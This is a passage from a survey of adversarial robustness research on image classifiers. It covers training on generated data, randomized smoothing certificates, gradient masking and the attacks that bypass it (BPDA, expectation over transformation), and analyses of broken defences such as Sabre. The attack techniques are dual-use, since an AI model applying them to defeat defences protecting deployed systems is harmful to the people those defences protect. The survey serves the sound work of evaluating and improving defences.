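| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million generated | 400 | 86.94% | 63.58% |
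| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 1 million generated | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 5 million generated | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

An epoch here means 50,000 images, whatever their source, so the column shows how much training each network received. The longest runs processed 100 million images, ten times as many as the first. With eleven pairs of passes per image, they took about 110 times as much computation as ordinary training for 200 epochs.

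Besides adding images between the first two runs, Gowal and colleagues doubled the batch size and the length of training, and changed the learning-rate schedule. These other changes probably account for little of the 8.7-point gain. The new schedule added about 0.2 points, and on a smaller network without extra images, doubling the training from 200 to 400 epochs slightly lowered robust accuracy.

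The 66.10% and 70.69% runs used the same batch size and number of epochs, but the better one used half as many generated images. The newer generator's images were statistically closer to real ones. It could also produce an image of a requested class, so Wang and colleagues no longer needed a classifier to guess the labels. This change added 0.9 points on a smaller network. They also used label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of each label. It added another 0.5 points in a similar test. More realistic images therefore account for most of the 4.6-point difference.

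Robust accuracy rose by 13.55 points from the first row to the last. The first million generated images, together with twice as much training, account for 6.4 of those points. The other 7.1 come from better images and greater scale, meaning more images and longer training. How much each contributes depends on which change comes first, because better images help more at greater scale. Switching to the newer generator adds 2.0 points at a million images but 4.6 at the largest scale. Increasing the scale adds 2.5 points with the old generator and 5.2 with the new one.

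Longer training doesn't help without more images either. When Wang and colleagues trained a smaller network with no generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised it from 63.69% to 67.31%.

All seven runs used the TRADES loss from 2019. Earlier changes to the training method did help. Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES with a smoother activation function and with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's weights instead of the final ones. At equal network size and without extra images, their combination beat the previous best result by 3.1 points. Adding images to the same recipe brought a gain several times as large. Extra data also contributed a good deal to the steep rise in leaderboard scores before 2020, since the 2019 record of 59.53%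 already relied on the 500,000 extra photographs.

Training on generated images was a new idea, and it went against a widespread belief that such images were too uniform to train better classifiers. However, the diffusion models came from research on image generation, and Wang and colleagues set their record largely by swapping in a better one. The exact definition of robustness made it easy to see that the swap had worked, but it did not lead anyone to a fundamentally different defence, which Gowal and colleagues had suggested in 2020 might be needed.

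*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that diffusion models can help with more than generating images. During training, the classifier also learns to match a diffusion model's internal representations, which consistently improved adversarial training across several settings and datasets.

Training with these methods takes so much compute that Wang and colleagues could not repeat every experiment to measure how much the results vary by chance, though five runs of a smaller network differed very little. They also called it inefficient to need millions of generated images for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10.

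### Certified robustness by majority vote

Robust accuracy measured with attacks can still fall when someone finds a better attack, however long the model was trained. Certified robustness removes that risk with a mathematical guarantee that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. By 2019, methods that check a network exactly had not scaled beyond about 100,000 internal values, far too few for ImageNet.

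Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by treating the network as a black box. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, and has an ordinary "base" classifier label them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. A small change to the image shifts all the noisy copies only slightly, which can't overturn a lopsided vote.

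Cohen and colleagues worked out how large a change is safe by finding the worst case. Suppose there are two labels, and the base classifier answers "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies, where p is above one half and the noise has standard deviation σ. If an attacker then moves the image by δ, the classifier that loses the most "cat" votes, among all those consistent with p, is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

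Along the direction of δ, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve. A flat boundary that leaves a share p on the "cat" side lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre, where Φ⁻¹ is the function that converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. The attack moves the centre towards the boundary by the length of δ divided by σ. In the worst case, the share of "cat" votes therefore falls to

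$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as the length of δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. With more than two labels, the radius depends on the shares of the winner and the runner-up:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 90% of the copies are classified as "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attack of length 0.5 moves the centre by one standard deviation and leaves at least 61% of the votes for "cat". An attack of length 0.7 could reduce that share to 45% and change the answer. If 99% of the copies had been classified as "cat", the radius would have been 1.16.

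In practice nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies, using a cautious lower bound. The guarantee then holds with a stated confidence instead of absolutely. If the classifier labels 1,000 out of 1,000 copies "cat", we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. A larger radius requires more copies, and the classifier has to process them all for each certified image.

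Cohen and colleagues reported these ImageNet results in 2019. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

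Later work has improved on these figures. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how researchers obtained larger radii by combining smoothing with adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues mention work from 2022 that used generative models to strengthen certified defences.

Certified scores tend to be lower than scores measured with attacks, partly because attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while certificates are calculated for the worst base classifier that fits the votes, and the real one may be more robust. The noise also makes images harder to recognise, which is why clean accuracy in the table falls as σ rises.

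The gap is much larger on the standard benchmarks because they define the attacker's budget differently. Gaussian noise certifies a limit on the overall length of the change, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a change of length 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74. To certify that radius with σ at 0.5, the base classifier would have to label about 99.97% of the noisy copies correctly, and confirming this with 99.9% confidence would require about 27,000 sampled copies, all labelled correctly. For ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the 4/255 budget allows a change of length 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

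Smoothing compares much better when the budget limits the perturbation's overall length. The best ImageNet network that Rice and colleagues trained for such a budget had a robust accuracy of 37% at a radius of 0.3, measured with PGD, while Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5. A guarantee need not mean a lower score, though this comparison doesn't show that smoothing is the better method, because Rice and colleagues were studying overfitting and not trying to set a record.

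## Why most published defences failed when attacked properly

Most defences have no certificate, so the only evidence for them is that somebody attacked the model and failed. The score from such an attack is only an upper bound on the model's true robustness, so a weak attack makes a defence look strong.

Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under attack depended almost entirely on which attack was used. It classified 93.52% of unaltered images correctly, and its designers had reported 31.4% accuracy under attack. Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only to 89.48%, which would still be far above the leaderboard's record today. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 35.82%, and Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio loss lowered it to zero.

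Carlini and colleagues want researchers to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how that defence works. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because people developed and tuned them against older defences. An adaptive attacker works out why the new design might stop an existing attack, then changes the attack accordingly.

### How gradients become useless to an attacker

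Gradient masking can occur when the gradient an attack follows is missing, noisy or wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They traced the masking to three causes and found a way around each.

One cause is a step in the computation that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that shows which thresholds the value has passed. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value by the full budget of 0.031 gives 0.691, which has the same code, so the gradient for that pixel is zero. But a pixel at 0.68 can reach 0.711, which changes its code to 1111111000. The attacker can therefore still alter what the network receives, even though the gradient no longer shows which pixels to change.

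Athalye and colleagues recovered a usable gradient with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defence to get its label, but replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth function when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, the smooth function was a ramp instead of a sudden jump. Many other defences clean up an image before classifying it. Cleaning barely changes the image, so the attacker can often compute the gradient as if that step did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations.

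Thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 50% alone and 80% when combined with adversarial training. The BPDA attack lowered these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47% in the same study, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The encoding had weakened the attack used to generate the training images, so the network never learned to withstand a stronger one.

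Randomness masks gradients in a different way. One ImageNet defence randomly resized and padded each photograph before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one size and position was a poor guide to the next. The designers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of sizes and positions and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over fresh random draws, a method known as expectation over transformation, and reduced accuracy to zero.

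The remaining cause is very long computations. PixelDefend, another defence from 2018, uses an image generator to turn each picture into a more probable one before classifying it. The gradient can shrink towards zero or grow out of control as the attacker traces it back through this process. PixelDefend's designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought a full attack was too difficult to run. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip the generator when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 9%.

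### Signs of masking

Some comparisons between attacks have a right answer that is known in advance, and a wrong answer suggests masking. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- An attack that takes many steps should do better than one that takes a single step.
- An attacker who can see the model should do better than one who can't.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change should succeed on every image.
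- Random sampling within the budget should not find successful changes where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget should lead to more successful attacks.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe a similar check in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. An attack should do better with more computing power, so if extra steps make no difference, it may have stalled.

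Thermometer encoding failed the second comparison in its designers' own experiments. Images made to fool a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack with full access left it at 80%. This was evidence of masking, but the designers published 80% as the model's robustness.

A defence can pass all five comparisons and still mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They focused on defences that inject random noise into the network. The apparent robustness of these defences often comes mainly from masking.

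### The re-evaluations

By 2017 some researchers had given up on labelling attacked images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. Six performed much worse than claimed even when the attacker did not know a detector was in place. When the attacker did know, all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

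One of the detectors was a digit classifier with an extra label for "adversarial", trained on attacked images. It caught 98.5% of the attacks made against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on this classifier, looking for changes that would produce a chosen wrong digit. They succeeded every time, and the average size of the change only rose from 2.05 to 2.26. Attacking other detectors required a new loss function that rewarded fooling the classifier and the detector together. The most obvious loss function often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

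Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke one of these partially and six completely, leaving the six with accuracies between 0% and 9%. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training, one of them the method of Mądry and colleagues.

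The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found digits among the generator's outputs that the classifier got wrong. A perfect version of the defence would leave such digits unchanged and so fail. The real version finds the closest digit only approximately, which disrupted the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

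These studies changed how researchers tested their defences. Almost no defences published by 2017 were tested with an adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the newer defences were therefore more robust. It covered thirteen from three leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all of them whatever the result. Almost all of the papers that proposed them had included an adaptive attack.

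Tramèr and colleagues broke every defence they tested. They aimed only to show that each model's published accuracy under attack was much too high, not to bring it down to zero. Even so, they found that most of the defences added nothing to the robustness of a baseline model. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. In other cases, the loss that the attack maximised was a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could have missed a change that fooled the model.

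One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, was meant to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch different units on and make the prediction jump. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy, but Croce and Hein lowered that to 18.5% with AutoAttack, a set of several attacks. FAB, one of the gradient-based attacks in the set, did not fool the model on any additional images. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered accuracy to 20.44% on its own, and this difference is a sign of gradient masking.

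Croce and Hein tested far more models by running the same attacks on all of them. All but one of the 49 models without randomness scored lower than their designers had reported, and the exception scored only 0.03 points higher. Thirteen scored more than 10 points lower, and eight of those scored more than 30 points lower. In seven of nine tests on models that use randomness, accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure.

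Most of Croce and Hein's 49 models lost only a few points, whereas most of the defences in the three earlier studies collapsed. This is mainly because many of the 49 used some form of adversarial training. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of exactly 8/255, sixteen scored within 6 points of their published figures and the other nine lost between 11 and 40 points. Published robustness figures tended to be slightly too high for adversarial training and far too high for most other ideas.

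Some of the highest published scores were far too high. As of early 2020, the top two among those 25 models were 68.7% and 66.9%. Under AutoAttack they fell to 36.45% and 26.93%, well below the 44.04% of the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues.

### A defence broken by one character

Standard tests and published guidelines did not end such failures. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed a recording of himself breaking a defence that had appeared earlier that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. The model classified about 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on a subset of the images, accuracy rose to 100%. He reasoned that steps in the opposite direction should make the model less accurate. He changed one character in the attack to reverse the steps, and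 accuracy fell to 5%.

The talk does not name the defence, but the details match Sabre, which processes an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) describes breaking Sabre four times, because its designers changed the code after each attack. The single character that broke the fourth release was a minus sign in front of the attack's step size. A different change, one line long, had broken the original release.

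| Release of Sabre | What stopped the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | An unnecessary use of BPDA, which replaced a good gradient with a worse one | Removed BPDA | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step with a faulty gradient that pointed away from successful attacks | Added BPDA | 0%, on a model Carlini trained himself |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels, which made the gradient zero | Left out the rounding during the attack | 0% |
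| Fourth | A gradient that pointed the wrong way, for unknown reasons | Reversed the steps | 4% |

The Sabre paper contained results that no correct test could have produced. It reported about 92.66% accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such attacks can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than guess. On a dataset of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under twenty steps of PGD. The conference's reviewers had accepted the paper, but when Carlini gave GPT-4 screenshots of it and the evaluation guidelines he and his colleagues had published in 2019, GPT-4's answers identified both problems.

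Sabre's designers also misunderstood what an adaptive attack is. The paper claims robustness to adaptive attacks, but they told Carlini they meant AutoAttack, which is the same for every defence. They compared Sabre with ME-Net, a similar defence and one of the thirteen Tramèr and colleagues had broken. According to Carlini, they knew about that attack but neither mentioned it nor tried anything like it on Sabre.

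This is Carlini's side of a dispute, and his criticism is harsh. However, the designers accepted that his first attack reduced Sabre's accuracy to zero, and he published the exact lines he changed, so anyone with the code can repeat the test. Because the problem was precisely defined, a specialist who examined Sabre could easily prove that it failed, but the precise definition didn't make the designers or the reviewers check first.

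### Corrections to recent results

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) is a much milder case. It added a small operation before each activation function in the CIFAR-10 model that then held the leaderboard record. The correction of its robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10% erased the reported gain over the original model.

Croce and colleagues' list of downloadable models gives the lower figure without explaining it, but the design of MeanSparse suggests a reason. The added operation replaces any internal value in the network that is close to its average over the training images with that average. If the average is 2.0 and the operation covers everything within 0.3 of it, inputs of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 all become 2.0. The gradient across that range is zero, as it is for rounded pixels. Amini and colleagues added the operation only after training because they knew that no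 training signal could pass back through the range, and an attacker's gradient has to pass through the same range.

Gradient masking is therefore the most likely explanation, though this is still an inference from the design. Amini and colleagues may have made the problem worse by how they chose the width of the range. They tried different widths and, among those that did not harm clean accuracy, kept the one with the best measured robustness. If a wider range weakens the attack, this search will tend to select wider ranges whether or not they make the model more robust.

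A second MeanSparse model on the list scores 68.94%, about 2 points below the model it was built from. Neither comparison proves that the operation does harm, because the original models might also score slightly lower under whatever attack produced the lower figures.

Attacks can also contain errors. In 2024, an adaptive attack appeared to break the multi-resolution self-ensemble, a defence proposed that year. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) attributed part of the attack's success to a bug that let it change pixels by up to 160/255, twenty times the permitted 8/255. When the attack stayed within the limit, the defence kept some of its robustness. Claimed breaks therefore need checking too, but this check is easy because it only requires measuring how much each pixel changed.

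The same pattern has appeared in research on less common types of network. Units in a spiking neural network either fire or stay silent, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and researchers have to use a substitute. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, presented at a computer-vision conference in 2026, argues that these substitutes also tend to vanish during an attack. It describes a substitute that adapts to the inputs as the attack proceeds, and a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. These stronger attacks succeeded much more often across several kinds of spiking network and adversarial training, so earlier work had significantly overestimated the networks' robustness. Athalye and colleagues had described the same problem in ordinary networks eight years earlier.

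### Why researchers test their own defences weakly

The person who designs a defence usually also chooses the attacks that test it. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so adding another attack can lower the score but never raise it. A researcher who spends a month improving the attack therefore cannot raise the score, but might by spending that month on the defence. Conference reviewers and readers notice high scores, and a paper correcting an inflated score may not appear until much later.

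Schwinn and colleagues blame this kind of incentive for much of the field's lack of progress. They argue that researchers focused on improving benchmark numbers and paid too little attention to rigorous testing, which led to many improvised defences that gave later work nothing solid to build on. As evidence, they point out that most of these defences later proved flawed, and that standard attacks available at the time of publication were often enough to expose the flaws. These failures fit the incentive explanation, but a lack of skill could also explain them. Their position paper, which is mainly about language models, does not try to separate the two.

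Other evidence suggests that dishonesty, at least, was rare. The designers of all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied had published their code or provided it on request. Anyone who knew their results were false would have had good reason to withhold it. When the designers learned of the attacks, all but one group agreed that they worked, and the remaining group did not reply.

Self-deception is a more plausible explanation. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers who have put a lot of effort into a defence can easily believe it works, especially when the first attacks fail. They advise researchers to change their frame of mind completely at that point and try as hard as they can to break it. Few people are good at both building defences and breaking them. Carlini said in his talk that he could tell within two days whether a new image defence works, but that explaining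 how to do this properly takes about fifty pages. The few specialists with this skill mostly see a defence after it has been published.

### Whether bad testing explains the slow progress

Bad testing wasted a great deal of work. Researchers designed defences that did nothing, reviewers accepted them, and specialists then spent months showing that they failed. Bad testing also gave a false picture of the state of the art. The highest published score among Croce and Hein's models in early 2020 was 68.7%, and the corrected record on the leaderboard did not pass that figure until February 2023, when a paper reached 70.69%. Someone who trusted the published scores would have seen hardly any progress for three years, while the corrected record rose by about 11 points.

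After AutoAttack and RobustBench gave researchers a common test in 2020, the best CIFAR-10 score rose more slowly than before. This suggests that bad testing was not the main obstacle. If it had been, fixing it should have sped up progress. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because the easiest improvements may have come first and later ones needed far more training data. Still, weak attacks can't easily explain the slow rise, because the scores came from strong attacks.

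Bad testing also did not hide the method that worked. Athalye and colleagues confirmed in 2018 that adversarial training held up, and the leading models have used it ever since. Researchers therefore had a sound starting point two years before AutoAttack existed. The early gains might have come sooner if false results had not drawn some researchers elsewhere. That would have changed when the record was reached more than how high it is, unless those researchers had found something better.

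A defender of the bad-testing explanation could reply that standard scoring removed false progress but also discouraged the unusual ideas that real progress might have needed. RobustBench's rules exclude models with randomness, zero gradients or an optimisation loop, which covers many of the ideas people had tried. A researcher with such an idea can't get it onto the leaderboard and may make another small change to adversarial training instead. People may also fit their models to the fixed test, as may have happened with MeanSparse, although Croce and colleagues accept outside attacks partly to counter this.

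The reply is somewhat persuasive, but the evidence for it is limited. The best ImageNet score rose by more than 21 points after 2020 under the same rules, so fast progress was possible under them, at least on ImageNet. The kinds of defence that the rules exclude had also done badly before the rules existed, as the tests of random models show. Schwinn and colleagues strongly criticise chasing benchmark numbers, but they still recommend shared leaderboards and standard benchmarks for language models.

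The one clear exception is methods that come with a mathematical guarantee. Croce and colleagues note that some of these, such as randomised smoothing, make models substantially more robust even though they break the rules. Randomised smoothing works only because it adds noise, so a leaderboard limited to methods that suit a standard attack would have excluded it.

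## Theoretical reasons to expect robustness to be hard

Better testing after 2020 did not speed up progress on CIFAR-10, so the problem itself may be hard. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
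- The data would be enough, but finding the classifier takes too much computation.
- Nobody has found the right training method yet.

If no robust classifier exists, further work on the benchmark is pointless. If the obstacle is a shortage of data or computing power, more spending can overcome it, at least up to a point. If the obstacle is a missing method, a new idea might help. Theorists have argued for each of these possibilities, mostly by analysing artificial data simple enough for proofs. How much each argument matters depends on whether photographs resemble that data.

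### High-dimensional geometry

The broadest arguments apply to every possible classifier. They rely on concentration of measure, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines using the largest fraction of a space that can lie further than a distance ε from a region covering at least half of it. In many high-dimensional spaces, this fraction shrinks exponentially as ε grows.

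On an ordinary globe of radius 1, about 55% of the surface lies in the northern hemisphere or within 0.1 of it. On a sphere of the same radius in 500 dimensions, at least 94.8% does, and in 3,072 dimensions, all but about one part in seven million does. Any other region covering half the sphere has at least as much of the surface nearby. So if a classifier labels half of such a high-dimensional sphere "dog" and the other half "cat", almost every "cat" point is close to a "dog" point, wherever the boundary lies.

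Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task with a simple solution. The classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point with 500 coordinates lies on, where the spheres share a centre and have radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million examples and found no errors on 20 million new ones. They still found errors using an attack restricted to the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

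Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error cannot exceed roughly Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, also used for certified robustness. In 500 dimensions, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9999% cuts the error rate ten-thousandfold but only raises this limit from 0.10 to 0.21.

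This bound does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Bubeck and colleagues point out that such a classifier is easy to write down for the two spheres, because a point's distance from the centre determines which sphere it is on. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a way to learn a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same task. The theorem therefore does not rule out robustness, but makes it depend on very low error rates.

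Real images are also less evenly spread than points on a sphere. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, vary far more in some directions than in others, so errors can be further from them. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow errors about five times as far away at a similar error rate.

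Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar theorem for lists of pixel values between 0 and 1. It concerns any label that the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. For a random image that really belongs to that class, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, either straight away or after a change of overall length ε or less, is at least

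$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

U measures how concentrated the class is. It equals 1 if its images are spread evenly over all possible images, and 1,000 if they are spread evenly over a thousandth of them.

The 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10 allows a change of length up to 1.74. At that length the fraction multiplying U is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the theorem guarantees nothing once U exceeds about two billion. Photographs are almost certainly more concentrated than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If knowing the rest of the picture narrowed 31 of the 3,072 values to half their range, U would be 2³¹, or 2.1 billion.

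This calculation also allows the attacker to concentrate the whole change on a few pixels, which the benchmark's rules forbid. If the limit applies to each pixel value instead, the formula is the same with ε set to 0.031, but the result is negative even when U is 1, so it guarantees nothing. A better proof would not improve this bound much, because Shafahi and colleagues found that some regions nearly reach it.

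Shafahi and colleagues also doubt that the number of dimensions makes images vulnerable. Replacing each pixel of a digit with a block of identical pixels adds dimensions without changing the task, and they proved that this leaves the limits on robustness unchanged once the size of the allowed change is scaled to match. An MNIST digit enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels has 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of photographs within each class. They call the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change.

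One geometric argument does apply to real photographs, because the researcher supplies the randomness. Suppose someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, and a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains in detail, implies that at least half of the noisy copies are within 2.33σ of an image the classifier mislabels. The noise typically has a length of 55σ, so those copies are more than twenty times closer to an error than to the original photograph. Rare mistakes on noisy images therefore imply that many of those images have adversarial examples nearby. As with the spheres, though, the argument doesn't apply to a classifier that doesn't make the mistakes.

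More recent theory has extended the geometric results to particular network designs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks, a common type of image network, have adversarial examples at any fixed depth and any width if their weights are random. This helps to explain why networks start out vulnerable, but the theorem does not cover trained networks, because training changes the weights.

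People are the simplest evidence that robust classifiers exist. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) object to an earlier bound on all classifiers because it also applies to human vision. Such a bound cannot explain why networks fail on altered images that people still recognise. People do misread some attacked images, so their example does not show that 100% robust accuracy is possible.

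### A conflict with accuracy

Even if robust classifiers exist, they might have to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where this is unavoidable. Each input is labeled plus or minus. It has one reliable feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each a noisy number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of η for plus inputs and −η for minus inputs.

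With 3,072 weak features and η at 0.054, the sign of a single weak feature is right only 52% of the time, but the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or about 0.11, can shift each weak feature's mean from η to −η. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, while the reliable feature keeps its sign.

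The conflict comes from inputs whose reliable feature points to plus and whose weak features point to minus. Without an attacker, 5% of minus inputs look like this, and an input that does is almost always a minus. But an attacker can make 95% of plus inputs look the same way. The classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so it must give the same answer in both. If it follows the reliable feature, it loses up to 5 points of clean accuracy and gains up to 95 points of robust accuracy, or 19 points for each one lost.

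The general bound has the same form. If the reliable feature is right with probability p, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\left(1 - \text{clean accuracy}\right)$$

When the reliable feature matches the label with probability p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More training data does not relax the bound, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from the data distribution.

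Some experiments on images fit this theory. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when they had many. The gap in clean accuracy on the leaderboard fits it too, but better methods might avoid that loss. Clean and robust accuracy rose together on CIFAR-10, so the earlier models were not at the limit of any such trade-off.

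*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) responds to the theory by measuring how far apart the classes are. If any two images with different labels differ by more than 16/255, twice the attacker's budget, in at least one pixel value, then an attacked image is still closer to its original than to any image with another label. A classifier that gave each picture the label of the nearest image in the whole dataset, test images included, would then be right on every image in the dataset, attacked or not. The paper found that the classes in standard image datasets are further apart than the attacker's budget, and concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic".

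This is good evidence that a robust model is possible on the benchmarks, but it doesn't show how to train one. The nearest-image classifier needs the labels of the test images in advance, so nobody could build it from the training data alone. The paper also acknowledges that an unlimited supply of photographs might include closer pairs of differently labeled images that are too rare to appear in the test sets.

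### The demand for data

The training set may be too small to identify a robust classifier. Schmidt and colleagues examined this possibility with two classes, "plus" and "minus", whose inputs are lists of d numbers. The average of the plus class is an unknown list whose entries have a typical size of 1, and the average of the minus class is the same list with the signs reversed. Each input is its class average with Gaussian noise added, and the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to the fourth root of d.

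Suppose d is 3,072 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. A learner who has seen a single plus example can use its numbers as the weights of a linear classifier. Most of those weights are badly wrong, since the noise is four times as large as the signal. But when the learner multiplies them by the numbers in a new plus input and adds up the products, the total averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 940. The errors in the weights are independent of the noise in the new input, so they mostly cancel, and the label is almost always right.

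An attacker can make the same errors add up. If the attacker changes each number by 0.3 in the direction opposite to its weight, the total falls by about 3,030. The average total is then close to zero, so the classifier gets roughly half of the inputs wrong. Averaging several examples makes the weights more accurate and removes most of the error that the attacker exploits. Here, four examples bring the error rate under attack below 1%.

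The gap is small here but grows with the dimension. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy however large d is, while the number n needed for robust accuracy lies between two limits:

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

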